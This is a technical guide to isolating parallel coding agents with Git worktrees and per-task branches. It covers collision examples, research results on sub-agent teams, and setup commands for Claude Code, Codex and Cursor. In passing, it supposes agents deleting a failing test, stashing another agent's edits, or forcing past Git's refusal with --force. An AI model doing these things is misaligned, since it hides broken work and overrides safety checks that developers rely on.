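# Git worktrees and per-task branches for isolating parallel coding agents

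## What Git tracks, and how agents collide in one directory

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands in a loop until it finishes a programming task. Developers now often run several agents at once on one project. To stop the agents from overwriting each other's work, developers commonly give each task its own branch and its own directory, called a worktree. Both are features of Git, the version-control program most software projects use to record the history of their files.

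The model only turns text into text. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) explains that a surrounding program, called the harness, does the rest. In a repeated loop, the harness gives the model the current state of the work, carries out any tool requests in the model's output, such as opening a file or running the tests, and returns the results. The agent therefore works from a copy of each file as it was when the harness last opened it, and that copy doesn't update if the file on disk later changes.

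### Commits, branches and the index

Git stores history as commits. A commit is a snapshot of every file that Git tracks, with a pointer to the commit or commits before it. A branch is a name that points to one commit and moves forward with each new commit on that branch, so creating a branch copies no files and takes almost no time or disk space. Checking out a branch fills the project's directory with the files from that branch's latest commit. Git records which branch is checked out in HEAD, a pointer that normally names the current branch.

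The working files are the ordinary files on disk that people and agents edit. The index, or staging area, holds the content that will go into the next commit. `git add` copies a file's current contents into the index. `git commit` saves a snapshot of the index as a new commit and moves the current branch to it, according to the glossary in Git's manual. Git has no copy of an edit until a person or agent adds or commits it.

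Developers can configure Git to ignore installed packages, build output and local settings, such as a `.env` file containing passwords. Git leaves ignored files out of commits, and switching branches normally leaves them in place.

A merge brings the changes from one branch into another. Git combines the changes made on each side since the two branches diverged. If the changes conflict, Git stops so that a person or an agent can resolve the conflict. On hosting services such as GitHub, a merge often starts as a pull request, a proposal that shows the branch's changes so others can review them before they reach the main branch.

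### A lost update

Suppose a web shop computes its prices in one file, `pricing.py`. Agent A's task is to add discount codes, and agent B's is to fix a rounding error. Both run in the same directory.

1. A reads `pricing.py`.
2. B reads the same file, corrects the rounding function and saves.
3. B writes a test for the correction, runs it, sees it pass and reports the task complete.
4. A adds a discount function to the copy it read in step 1 and saves the whole file.

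The rounding fix is gone, but B's test and report still describe it. Git cannot restore the fix because B never committed it. The differences since the last commit include a discount function and a new test, but no change to the rounding function, which is back to its committed state. The next test run fails, and whoever investigates finds a test for behavior that the code never seems to have had. An agent might reasonably delete the test.

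Committing earlier would only partly help. B's version would survive in the history, but A's save would still overwrite the file on disk, and A's next commit would record the removal of B's changes as though it were intentional.

Edit tools that replace a few lines instead of the whole file make this exact sequence rarer. They do not cure stale knowledge, which does damage across files as well. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, give a precise condition for a safe write. Give every file a version number that rises by one at each change, and let S be the set of pairs (g, v) such that the agent has read file g at version v. A write is valid only if, for every pair in S, v is still the current version of g. The condition can fail in two ways:

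- In a direct conflict, another agent has changed the very file that the agent is about to write, as in the pricing example.
- In a stale dependency, another agent has changed some other file that the agent read earlier and relied on. If B had altered the rounding function so that it required a currency, and A had then written a checkout page that called it the old way, A would have overwritten nothing and the shop would still break.

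An ordinary directory doesn't check whether a write breaks the condition. Liu and colleagues built STORM, a system that keeps all agents in one directory and rejects any write that does, returning the current contents so the agent can try again.

Such overwrites happen in practice. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 programming tasks in a mode that lets a main agent start sub-agents and work alongside them. Annotators read all 1,062 runs and found 804 coordination failures in 650 of them. Of these failures, 213 were concurrent writes to the same or related files. In one Codex run, the main agent had already written and built a Rust version of an existing library when a sub-agent replaced the main source file and the build file with a differently organized version. The main agent noticed and had to reconcile the two.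 The final program passed its official test, so the overwrite could not be detected from the score alone.

Those sub-agents were dividing up a single task, so they probably worked in the same files more often than agents on unrelated tasks would. The roughly one-quarter figure is also a share of the failures, not of all runs.

### One index and one HEAD

Two agents working in one directory can collide even if they never open the same file, because they share one index and one HEAD. If agent A runs `git add discounts.py` and agent B runs `git add rounding.py` before A commits, A's commit will contain both files under A's message, and B will have nothing left to commit. *Git Worktrees for Parallel AI Agents* (Mikhalev, 2026) measured this effect with two writers sharing an index. When the writers paused for 200 milliseconds between staging and committing, all 333 commits contained the other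 writer's file. The shared index also lost 4 files in 2,000 tries. With a separate worktree for each writer, both counts were zero. An agent that consults its model between staging and committing will often pause for much longer than 200 milliseconds.

Git also locks the index while a command is changing it, so a second command that tries to change it at the same time fails with an error. This is less harmful than a silent collision, because the error alerts the agent.

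A shared HEAD can do more damage. *Maximize Git Efficiency with Parallel Agents and Worktrees* (Adron, 2026) describes one agent checking out a different branch while another is halfway through editing a file. A checkout rewrites every tracked file that differs between the two branches. If B switches the shop's directory to an older release to fix the rounding there, functions that A read a minute ago may take different arguments or be missing. A's tests then run against a mixture of two versions, and A's next commit lands on B's branch because HEAD now points there.

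Git refuses to switch branches when the switch would overwrite uncommitted edits. But if a file is identical on both branches, uncommitted edits to it carry over to the new branch without warning. An agent whose switch is refused may well run `git stash` to get past this, which sets aside the uncommitted edits to tracked files in the directory, including A's.

In *One Trunk, Many Branches*, Hoppe (2026) traces collisions between agents to a habit from ordinary software development, where one developer had one computer and one checkout. Coding agents, or at least Hoppe's own Claude Code, behave as if nobody else were using the directory. When two agents share a directory, tests run against states of the code that should never exist, and nobody can tell which agent made which change.

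### Why a branch alone is not enough

Giving each agent its own branch separates their commits but not their working files, because a directory can have only one branch checked out at a time. Two agents would either take turns or keep editing the same files while HEAD switched between their branches. A second clone of the repository does separate them, but Díaz and colleagues note that it takes up disk space and that the copies no longer share a history.

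A worktree is a directory of checked-out files with its own current branch and index, linked to an existing repository. The repository's original directory is the main checkout. According to the worktree page of Git's manual, a new worktree shares everything with the repository except a few files of its own, such as HEAD and the index.

| | Two branches, one directory | Two worktrees, one branch each |
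|---|---|---|
| Line of commits | separate | separate |
| Working files | shared | separate |
| HEAD and index | shared | separate |
| Store of commits and branch names | shared | shared |
| Ports, databases, temporary files | shared | shared |

By default, Git also blocks checking out the same branch in two worktrees, because a commit made in one would advance the branch without updating the files in the other.

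If each agent in the pricing example has its own worktree, A's stale copy no longer wipes out B's work. A still works from the version it read at the start and saves the whole file, but into its own directory, so B's test result still applies to B's code. When the developer merges the two branches, Git compares each version with the merge base, the latest commit the branches have in common. A's version differs from it by a discount function, and B's by a rounding fix. The merged file contains both changes as long as they are not on the same or neighboring lines. If both agents had rewritten the same lines, Git would have reported a conflict.

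Díaz and colleagues see this as the main benefit, because it moves conflicts from editing, when they go unnoticed, to merging, when standard tools detect them. Liu and colleagues see the same delay as the main drawback. By the time of the merge, each agent may have built a lot on a decision that is incompatible with the other's, and some of these mismatches merge cleanly and fail only when the program runs.

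### From urgent fixes to agent tools

Worktrees are much older than coding agents. Git 2.5 introduced them in July 2015 as the successor to an awkward script that did something similar. GitHub's *Git 2.5, including multiple worktrees and triangular workflows* (2015) presented them as a way to handle interruptions. A developer in the middle of a feature could fix an urgent bug on a new branch in a second directory, then delete that directory, without disturbing the unfinished feature. It also suggested running long tests in one directory while working in another. GitHub warned that the feature was experimental, and Git's manual still describes multiple checkouts in general that way.

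For years, many developers seem to have had little use for worktrees. In a September 2026 post on Emacs Redux, a blog about the Emacs text editor, an experienced programmer describes finding ordinary branches sufficient for a decade and learning that worktrees existed only when tools like Claude Code began creating one per task. This is only one account, but the makers of agent tools did adopt worktrees quickly. Cursor's *New Coding Model and Agent Interface*, the October 2025 release note for version 2.0 of the code editor, describes running up to eight agents on one prompt, with worktrees or remote machines keeping their files apart. OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* announced a desktop program with built-in worktrees in February 2026. In Claude Code, a developer can start any session in a new worktree with one option. According to Anthropic's documentation, sessions dispatched from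 its agent view move into their own worktrees before they edit anything.

### Edits that stay provisional

Besides keeping agents apart, worktrees are meant to keep each agent's edits provisional until someone has reviewed them, so that a bad edit does little harm. This is the larger idea, and it needs testing. Each agent's edits are in a separate directory on a separate branch, and the developer reads the diff, then merges or discards the branch. When a Claude Code session ends with work in its worktree, Claude Code prompts the developer to keep or remove it. According to Anthropic's documentation, removal deletes the directory and its branch, along with all the work in them. The files in the main checkout don't change.

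This holds only for tracked files. Agents in separate worktrees on one machine still share Git's own records, package caches, environment variables, ports, databases, temporary files and any outside services they call. If an agent deletes a table from a shared database, discarding the agent's branch does not restore the table. A new worktree also starts without ignored files, so installed packages and the `.env` file are missing until someone supplies them.

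Separate directories also don't necessarily improve the agents' code. Liu and colleagues had up to four agents divide the work of filling in 16 software libraries, and compared using worktrees with instructing the agents to keep to their own parts. On average, 63.8% of a library's tests passed with worktrees and 65.4% with instructions alone, while a single agent reached 66.4%. STORM, their own system, reached 82.5%. However, the agents in that experiment were splitting one closely connected job, and the scores measure whether the code works, not how much a developer benefits from being able to discard a bad attempt.

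## Deciding whether to run agents in parallel, and how many

A developer can give each agent a separate task, such as a bug fix or a new page, or split one large task among several agents. Researchers have mostly tested splitting, probably because coding benchmarks score one task at a time. Either way, someone has to work out which pieces of work can run at the same time.

### Which tasks can start now

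Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, give a precise rule. Their system, CAID, has one agent that acts as manager and splits a job among other agents, the engineers. The manager draws a graph in which each node is a unit of work, such as a file to write, and an arrow from u to v means that v depends on u. Let C be the set of units that are finished and already merged into the main branch. Then:

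v is ready to start if and only if u is in C for every arrow u → v.

A task that depends on another agent's changes has to wait until those changes are merged, even if they are already finished on a branch. In the web shop, suppose agent B changes the rounding function to require a currency, and the next task is a checkout page that calls this function. A worktree created from the main branch before B's branch is merged contains the old function, so an agent working there would write the wrong call.

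The rule sets the order of work but doesn't prevent overlap. The discount codes and the rounding fix don't depend on each other, so both are ready, but both change `pricing.py`. To limit overlap, CAID's manager gives files with strong or circular dependencies to the same engineer. It also marks some shared files as restricted, such as the `__init__.py` files that Python runs when it loads a package, and tells the engineers not to commit changes to them.

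A CAID run goes as follows:

1. The manager gets the repository into a state where it runs, adding empty functions where needed, and commits this to the main branch so that every engineer starts from the same base.
2. It assigns ready units to the engineers, each in its own worktree, and names the files and functions to write. Units that unlock other units or allow tests to run early go first.
3. Each engineer writes its code, runs the relevant tests, fixes what fails and commits.
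4. The manager tries to merge the commit. If there is a conflict, the engineer who made the commit pulls the main branch into its worktree, resolves the conflict and resubmits.
5. The manager updates the graph and gives that engineer another ready unit, or leaves it idle if there is none.

All of this depends on the manager drawing the right graph. Two CAID runs on the library minitorch passed 8.7% and 34.3% of the tests. In the better run, the manager assigned an engineer to `autodiff.py`, which much of the library needs. In the worse run, it never assigned that file. A single agent working alone passed 17.4%, more than the worse run.

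A split that looks clean can also have hidden dependencies. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had Codex rebuild an interpreter for the programming language Lua. The main agent wrote the core and gave each of the nine standard libraries to a sub-agent. Two of those libraries need access to the core's record of which functions are running, which no agent had provided. A single agent passed 76 tests that the group failed, and 69 of them needed that access. Each setup was run only once, but the mistake is easy to imagine in any project.

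### Worktrees compared with instructions

Geng and Neubig also tested whether the worktrees matter. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, they compared a single agent, a CAID team in worktrees, and a team sharing one directory, whose manager assigned separate files and warned the engineers not to interfere with each other. They used two benchmarks. In Commit0-Lite, agents fill in the missing functions of 16 Python libraries and are scored on how many tests pass. In PaperBench, they write the code behind 20 research papers, and a language model grades the result.

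| Average score (%) | One agent | Team in one directory | Team in worktrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0-Lite | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |
| PaperBench | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |

The two teams took similar numbers of steps, so the last two columns make a fairly clean comparison. The 3-point gap on Commit0-Lite is weak evidence, since the similar comparison by Liu and colleagues, described earlier, found a 1.6-point gap in the opposite direction. The 7.8-point gap on PaperBench is more convincing, though it comes from one model. Geng and Neubig explain the difference between the benchmarks by how much structure the manager starts with. A Commit0 library comes with files and imports that show where to divide the work, while in PaperBench the manager has to invent the structure from the text of a paper. If that is right, worktrees help most when nobody can predict which agent will need which file.

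The paper's headline gains over a single agent are much larger, at 25.6 points on PaperBench and 14.7 on Commit0-Lite. Both are for MiniMax 2.5, a weaker model that scored zero on 13 of the 20 papers when it worked alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained about 6 points on each benchmark. GLM 4.7 gained 7.4 and 3.6 points, and the 3.6-point gain was not statistically significant.

Across the three models and two benchmarks, CAID also cost 1.7 to 4.3 times as much as a single agent, and it took longer in all six comparisons. The engineer agents work at the same time, but merging and testing still happen one branch at a time. On cachetools, a library that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete alone, the team got the same perfect score but took three times as long and cost three times as much.

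Geng and Neubig nevertheless advise using a team from the start on long tasks, because trying a single agent first and then a team costs nearly the sum of both. This advice makes sense if the single agent usually fails, but less so for a developer who can recognize an easy task.

### More agents can do worse

CAID scored higher on Commit0-Lite with four engineers than with two, but lower with eight. On PaperBench, using more than two engineers increased cost and time but barely raised the score. The simpy library shows why eight engineers can do worse than four. With four, each engineer had their own files, and the result passed 92.1% of the tests. With eight, the manager assigned several engineers different functions in the same file, `events.py`, and the result passed 44.3%, compared with 77.9% for a single agent. Each of the eight had their own worktree, but this kept their edits separate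 only until the merge.

Anthropic's documentation gives similar advice about agent teams, a Claude Code feature in which several sessions share a task list and message each other. It recommends a single session or sub-agents instead of a team for sequential tasks, edits to the same file, and work with many dependencies. Teams don't put their members in separate worktrees, so Anthropic tells users to give each member its own set of files.

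Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, turn the choice into a small optimization problem. Let P be a way of dividing a project's files among agents. Its cost is

T(P) = W(P) + α · C(P)

where W(P) is the length of the longest chain of work that has to happen in sequence, C(P) is the total strength of the dependencies between files that belong to different agents, and α sets how much these dependencies count. Dividing the project more finely shortens the chain but cuts through more dependencies. Giving everything to one agent brings C(P) to zero and makes the chain as long as the whole job.

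Their program, Co-Coder, tries to find a good way to divide the work. It first makes a separate job of each file that many others import, such as a file of shared constants, because many agents will be waiting for it. It gives the files that import many others, such as the entry point, to one agent that connects the pieces. It then groups the remaining files by how strongly they depend on each other. It starts work on each file as soon as the files it needs are done.

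On 18 Python projects, a single agent passed 20.1% of the tests at an average cost of $1.03. Assigning one agent to each file raised the cost to $1.65 and the score to only 23.3%, because the agents wrote code that did not fit together and had to redo it. Co-Coder, which assigns each agent a group of related files, reached 34.1% for $0.67, in about half the single agent's time. All of these agents ran on gpt-5-mini, a small and now old model, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other models. The advantage of grouping related files over giving every file its own agent seems more likely to hold. When nearly every file depends on nearly every other, Co-Coder puts them all in one group and a single agent does the work.

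### What parallel sub-agents cost

CAID and Co-Coder are research systems, but Li and colleagues tested the parallel modes that come with existing products. They ran each of their 354 tasks with and without sub-agents, for 2,124 runs in total. The tasks ranged from fixing one issue in an existing project (SWE-bench Verified) to long sequences of dependent development work (LoopsBench).

| Tasks solved, with / without sub-agents (%) | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
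|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (100 short tasks) | 71 / 71 | 59 / 83 | 59 / 77 |
| RepoZero (150) | 41 / 40 | 27 / 43 | 39 / 37 |
| NL2Repo (26) | 58 / 35 | 65 / 58 | 46 / 58 |
| ProgramBench (50) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| LoopsBench (28 longest tasks) | 25 / 21 | 21 / 7 | 25 / 25 |

Sub-agents did the most harm on the short tasks, where two of the three agents solved far fewer issues with them. On LoopsBench they helped or made no difference, though Claude Code gained only four tasks. Across all tasks, Claude Code and Kimi Code did significantly worse with sub-agents, while Codex did slightly better, though its gain could be due to chance.

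Depending on the agent, runs with sub-agents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens, the units of text by which providers meter their models, as runs without them. They were also slower on average in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark. Among the 366 cases that an agent solved both with and without sub-agents, Li and colleagues found that the run with sub-agents finished at least 20% sooner in 46, so a developer who turns on sub-agents to save time usually won't save much.

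These results don't show how well worktrees work. Li and colleagues kept each product's default settings, and the cases they describe suggest that sub-agents shared directories. Kimi Code's sub-agents wrote their files into a shared workspace, and the Codex overwrite described earlier happened in a shared output directory. Lyu and colleagues say that Codex's sub-agents all worked in the same directory in their experiments. It is less clear how often Claude Code's sub-agents had separate directories in Li and colleagues' runs.

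Problems with shared state and merging were the largest of four groups, with 267 of the 804 failures. Of these, 213 were the concurrent writes already mentioned, which worktrees address, although some would have reappeared later as merge conflicts. Worktrees don't prevent the other 54, which involved contamination of the shared environment, such as two sub-agents recreating the same temporary directory.

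The remaining 537 failures, two-thirds of the total, involved dividing the work, supervising it or passing on information. One run on seqtk, a command-line tool for biological sequences, failed even though the work was divided sensibly. Kimi Code's main agent wrote the common parts first, then handed 22 commands to 20 sub-agents 17.5 minutes into a 40-minute limit. It waited for all of them to return, assuming each could take up to two hours. Only two had reported back when time ran out. No agent had combined or tested the pieces, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests. Time limits contributed to many of the other failures too. In 154 cases the main agent spent its budget on too many sub-agents, and in 128 a sub-agent stopped before it had finished. A developer with no fixed deadline would probably see fewer of these failures.

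Li and colleagues also looked at 131 pairs of runs in which sub-agents had helped. In some, the work split into separate pieces. When Kimi Code rebuilt the text-extraction library justext, its main agent wrote the core algorithm while eight sub-agents handled packaging and checks, which cut the time from 734 to 468 seconds with all tests still passing. In others, two agents attempted the same task. A Codex agent and its sub-agent each built a version of the game environment Halite, and the main agent combined the best parts into a program that passed 292 of 391 tests. Without sub-agents, Codex produced a program that didn't build.

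Newer models seem to need sub-agents less. Lyu and colleagues compared Codex with and without sub-agents on randomly drawn tasks that involved building whole programs or libraries, using three successive OpenAI models. Sub-agents raised the share of tests passed by 1 to 5 points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. For the same money, a single agent did as well or better. Two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, so one good or bad run is weak evidence.

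On 16 hard tasks, the gain from sub-agents was larger at first, but it shrank from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol, partly because the older models had stopped too early. In these tasks, the agent has a working copy of the program it must rebuild. A one-sentence instruction to try out that program thoroughly before writing any code raised a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent's score by 6.7 points and its cost by 50%, while using sub-agents raised the score by 8.8 points and the cost by 275%. GPT-6.1 Sol worked longer even without the instruction, and adding it didn't help. Most everyday tasks don't come with a working program to copy, but a good test suite might serve a similar purpose.

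### Separate tasks and the developer's attention

Running agents in parallel is easier to justify when their tasks are largely independent. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a system whose agents search for better algorithms by editing and testing code. With four agents on separate branches of the search, each in its own worktree, runs were an estimated 3.2 to 3.9 times faster than with one agent. The single-agent times were estimated by adding up the four agents' running times, so they don't account for any slowdown from sharing a machine. Still, the speedup is close to the maximum of four, and very different from the result when agents split one program.

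For a developer with a list of separate tasks, attention is more likely to be the limit. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft for *ParallelPilot*, all of whom regularly run several agent sessions at once. Eight usually ran three sessions, and most ran two to four. The most each person had ever run at once was typically three to eight, though one described sending small, isolated issues to 20 sessions in the cloud. The researchers recruited people with experience of parallel sessions, so the average developer may well manage fewer.

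The 14 developers mostly started a second session because they were waiting for the first. Eleven divided the work so that agents would not touch each other's output, two ran parallel agents only on separate projects, and one accepted the overlap and resolved merge conflicts later. Worktrees were one of several methods. One developer combined them with branches, while another worked on one branch at a time because using several became confusing. The second developer also found that reconciling overlapping work in one repository took longer than doing the tasks in sequence.

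All 14 participants described some problem with supervising agents. They forgot what they had asked an agent to do, or discovered that a session had been waiting for an answer while they looked at another. One participant, P3, called this "wasting my agent's time".

Long and colleagues then built a tool that shows which tasks depend on each other or change the same file, and which agents need attention. They tested it with 16 developers, who had 20 minutes to finish six tasks in a small project. With the tool, participants ran 3.3 agents at their busiest moment, compared with 2.3 without it, and completed 5.7 tasks rather than 4.2. They did not feel significantly more in control. The experiment left out code review and merging, which can take a large share of the time in real projects.

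A computer can run more agents at once than most people can follow. *Glite ARF* (2026) reports up to twelve simultaneous sessions, each in its own worktree, on a single Mac with 48 GB of memory. That setup relied on automatic checks between stages, so the researcher did not have to catch every error by reading.

### Choosing the tasks and the number

Two rough calculations give an upper limit on the number of agents, the first based on how the tasks depend on each other. Suppose the web shop has five tasks of similar length: the new rounding function, discount codes in the same file, a checkout page that uses the new rounding, a product search and a help page. The discount codes and the checkout page have to wait for the rounding function, so the longest chain is two tasks and the work takes at least two rounds, however many agents there are. Three agents can finish in two rounds by doing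 the rounding, search and help page first, then the discounts and checkout. A fourth would have nothing to do in the first round. In general, if there are more agents than the total work divided by the length of the longest chain (here 5/2, rounded up to three), the extra ones will mostly sit idle.

The second limit is the developer's time. If an agent works for a minutes on a task, and the developer then spends r minutes answering its questions, reviewing the result and merging it, one person can keep about 1 + a/r agents busy. With 20 minutes of agent work and 10 minutes of the developer's time per task, that is three agents, which is also the usual number in the interviews. The limit is higher for longer tasks with good tests and lower for vague tasks that need many corrections.

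The smaller of the two numbers is the one to use. In practice:

- Give a bug fix or other short task to one agent, and don't let it split the work further.
- Before starting, write down which files each task will probably change and what it needs from the other tasks. Start only tasks whose dependencies are already on the main branch.
- Put tasks that change the same file in one queue, so that each starts after the previous one has been merged. Do shared code first and leave connecting the pieces until last.
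- For a large task that doesn't divide cleanly, use one agent and spend the extra money on checking.
- Begin with two or three agents. Add another only if finished branches aren't already waiting for review.

The rule about shared files doesn't apply when several agents attempt the same task and the developer plans to keep one attempt and delete the rest. Each agent can rewrite `pricing.py` in its own worktree, because nobody will have to merge the versions.

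## Creating a branch and a worktree for each task

Two of the web shop's five tasks, the rounding fix and the product search, can start right away. The commands below give each one its own branch and directory. They assume that the main checkout is in `~/shop` and that the team's shared copy of the repository, on a service such as GitHub, has the usual name, `origin`.

```
cd ~/shop
git fetch origin
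git worktree add --no-track -b fix-rounding ../shop-rounding origin/main
git worktree add --no-track -b product-search ../shop-search origin/main
git worktree list
```

`git fetch` downloads the latest commits without changing any working files. Each `git worktree add` creates a branch with the name given after `-b`, then makes the directory and fills it with the files from the commit given last. That commit can be specified by a branch, a tag or a hash. Without `--no-track`, Git would record the remote's main branch as the new branch's upstream. A plain `git pull` would then merge from it, and under some settings a plain `git push` would send the agent's commits to main.

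The last command prints something like this:

```
/home/dev/shop           4e1f0a2 [main]
/home/dev/shop-rounding  9c3b7d1 [fix-rounding]
/home/dev/shop-search    9c3b7d1 [product-search]
```

Both new worktrees start from the same commit. The main checkout is on an older one here, because fetching doesn't move the local `main` branch. The developer can now start one agent per terminal:

```
cd ~/shop-rounding && claude     # first terminal
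cd ~/shop-search && codex        # second terminal
```

It is best to start the agent's session at the top of the worktree. Anthropic warns that when Claude Code's sandbox is on, commits fail by default if the session starts in a subdirectory.

If the developer gives only a path, as in `git worktree add ../shop-help`, Git creates a branch called `shop-help` from the commit the main checkout is on, or checks out an existing branch of that name. Nous Research's *Git Worktrees*, a guide for the coding agent Hermes, gives a command without `-b` and describes it as creating a new branch, but according to Git's manual, that form needs a branch that already exists locally or on a remote. `-B` is riskier than `-b`. If the branch name is taken, `-b` stops, while `-B` moves the existing branch to the new starting commit, so the branch no longer includes its earlier work.

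### What Git puts on disk

The new directory contains an ordinary copy of the tracked files, but not of the history. The main checkout has a directory called `.git`, and the worktree has a small text file of the same name with one line in it:

```
gitdir: /home/dev/shop/.git/worktrees/shop-rounding
```

This line points to a private subdirectory inside the main repository. Its most important files are:

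```
HEAD        ref: refs/heads/fix-rounding
index       (a binary file)
commondir   ../..
gitdir      /home/dev/shop-rounding/.git
```

When an agent runs `git add` in the worktree, Git follows the `.git` file to this subdirectory and writes to the index there. The `commondir` file points to the main `.git` directory, which holds the commits and branches shared by all worktrees. The `gitdir` file points back to the worktree, so Git can find it from the main repository.

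The links between the two directories are absolute paths by default, so moving either directory by hand breaks them. `git worktree move` moves a worktree and updates the links, and `git worktree repair` can usually fix links broken by a manual move. Copying a worktree is worse than moving it, because the copy has the same `.git` file and the two directories then share one HEAD and one index with no obvious sign of a problem. Scripts that read `.git/HEAD` directly also fail in a worktree, because `.git` is not a directory there. The manual recommends getting the path with `git rev-parse --git-path HEAD`.

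An incorrectly linked worktree can cause an agent's Git commands to affect the wrong checkout. Anthropic describes worktrees whose `.git` file points to the main repository's `.git` directory. In such a worktree, `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted edits, would act on the main checkout. Claude Code checks for this problem before using a worktree and stops if it finds it. An inherited `GIT_DIR` environment variable can cause a similar problem because it overrides the `.git` file. In a correctly linked worktree, `git rev-parse --git-dir` should print a path ending in `worktrees/` and the worktree's name.

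### One branch, one worktree

`git worktree add --force` overrides Git's refusal to check out one branch in two worktrees. Suppose two agents work on `fix-rounding` this way:

1. Both worktrees start at commit C0, with identical files.
2. Agent A corrects the rounding function and commits. The branch now points to the new commit, C1.
3. Agent B's HEAD names the same branch, so it now leads to C1 too. B's files and index still match C0.
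4. B edits a help text, stages it and commits. Git saves B's whole index as C2, with C1 as its parent.

B's index contained the old rounding function, so C2 undoes A's fix. Git reports no conflict, and the history looks as if B had removed the fix on purpose. A developer can still recover the fix from C1, but only if someone notices it is missing. Between steps 3 and 4, `git status` in B's worktree would have listed a staged change to the rounding function that B never made.

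OpenAI's *Worktrees* also warns of lost commits and inconsistent indexes. An agent that meets the refusal may well retry with `--force`, so it makes sense to forbid that in the project's instructions to agents. A second agent that needs to build on the branch can start a new branch from the same commit. One that only needs to read or test the code can do without a branch:

```
git worktree add --detach ../shop-check fix-rounding
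```

### Where the branch should start

The commands for the two tasks start each branch from the remote's main branch, so every task begins with the same code and a later pull request contains only the agent's commits. If a branch starts from the developer's current local work instead, the pull request also includes any commits the developer hasn't pushed. If the developer later rewrites those commits, someone has to move the agent's branch onto the new version.

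When a task depends on local work, its worktree should start from that work. This comes up most often with sub-agents. In Claude Code, a sub-agent's worktree starts from the remote's default branch, so if the main agent writes some shared functions and then delegates the rest of the job, its isolated sub-agents won't have those functions. Setting `worktree.baseRef` to `"head"` makes new worktrees start from the current local commit. The main agent still has to commit the functions first, because new worktrees don't include uncommitted edits.

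Even the default setting, `"fresh"`, can start a worktree from an old base. Claude Code fetches the default branch only if nobody has fetched the repository in the last 24 hours, and if the fetch takes more than five seconds, it uses the copy it has. Suppose the developer last fetched at nine and a colleague merges the rounding fix on GitHub at noon. If Claude Code creates a worktree for the discount codes at one o'clock, it will lack the fix that the task depends on. Running `git fetch origin` first solves this. Hermes fetches each time by default.

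### Named branch or detached HEAD

A worktree with a detached HEAD has no current branch. Its HEAD file contains a commit's hash instead of a branch name. An agent can still commit there, and HEAD moves forward, but no branch points to the new commits. If someone deletes the worktree before creating a branch or tag for the new commits, Git will eventually delete them.

OpenAI's Codex uses detached HEADs by default so that it can create many worktrees without filling the list of branches. This suits experiments that the developer will mostly throw away. If a result is worth keeping, the developer can create a branch for it with the "Create branch here" button or by running `git switch -c <name>` in a terminal. For work that should end in a pull request, it is safer to start with a named branch, and the name also shows what the agent was supposed to do.

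### Inside or outside the repository

Claude Code puts its worktrees in `.claude/worktrees/` inside the repository, and Hermes uses `.worktrees/`. This keeps a project's files together, but the main checkout then contains several copies of its own code. Anthropic advises adding the directory to `.gitignore` so that Git doesn't list the worktrees as untracked files. Test runners and search tools that don't read `.gitignore` may still pick up the copies.

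The nesting can also cause programs running in the worktree to use the wrong files. Node.js, for example, looks for packages in each parent directory in turn. Code in a worktree with no packages of its own can therefore load the main checkout's packages, and tests may pass with the wrong versions.

Neighboring directories such as `../shop-rounding` avoid both problems, but a harness may treat them as outside the project. Claude Code, for example, normally asks the developer for approval before Claude moves a running session to a worktree outside `.claude/worktrees/`. Starting the agent in the directory, as in the commands above, avoids this approval step.

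### A new worktree for each task, or a few permanent ones

A new worktree has no leftovers from earlier tasks, and its directory, branch and task all match. But each one needs its packages installed again. On a project where installation takes ten minutes, a few permanent worktrees can be more practical. The developer starts each new task in one of them on a new branch:

```
git fetch origin
git switch --no-track -c discount-codes origin/main
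```

Ignored files from the last task stay in place, including build output and any local database file, so a test may pass only because of something the previous agent left there. Codex also offers permanent worktrees and allows several conversations in the same one. If agents from two conversations edit there at the same time, the worktree doesn't isolate them from each other.

Reusing a worktree's name in Claude Code has a similar effect, because Claude Code opens the existing worktree. Under the `"fresh"` setting, it may first reset the worktree to the default branch, but only if the worktree is clean, is still on its original branch and has no commits that are missing from the default branch. It also skips the reset when the sandbox restricts file writes. Without a reset, the agent continues from the old commit, so a new name is safer for a new task.

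### How agent tools create worktrees

`claude --worktree rounding` replaces most of the manual steps by creating the directory and a branch called `worktree-rounding`, then starting Claude Code there. In Codex, the developer selects "Worktree" and a starting branch before sending the task. Cursor's *Worktrees* describes a similar choice in the editor's Agents Window, along with two chat commands. `/worktree` runs the rest of a chat in a separate checkout, and `/best-of-n` gives the same task to several models, each in its own worktree.

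| | Claude Code | Codex (desktop app) | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | `.claude/worktrees/` in the repository | `$CODEX_HOME/worktrees` | one root directory per machine |
| Starting commit | remote's default branch | branch the developer selects | unstated |
| Branch | new, `worktree-<name>` | none (detached HEAD) | unstated |
| Developer's uncommitted edits | left behind | copied if the selected branch has them | unstated |
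| Worktrees kept before automatic cleanup | no fixed number | 15 | 25 per machine |

In Cursor, running `git status` and `git log -1` in a new worktree shows what the agent started from. Cursor's limit of 25 worktrees covers all projects on the machine. To stay within it, Cursor can delete worktrees that a developer made with `git worktree add`, at least those in the directory it scans.

The Codex column needs some context because OpenAI's page on worktrees describes the earlier Codex app, which OpenAI turned into a new ChatGPT desktop app in July 2026, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026). The new app still offers a choice of modes, which OpenAI's Chinese-language page *Codex 环境* lists as local, worktree and cloud. In August, Vaughan's *Codex CLI Desktop Integration Patterns* (2026) described the same limit of about 15 and the same way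 of moving a conversation between the main checkout and a worktree.

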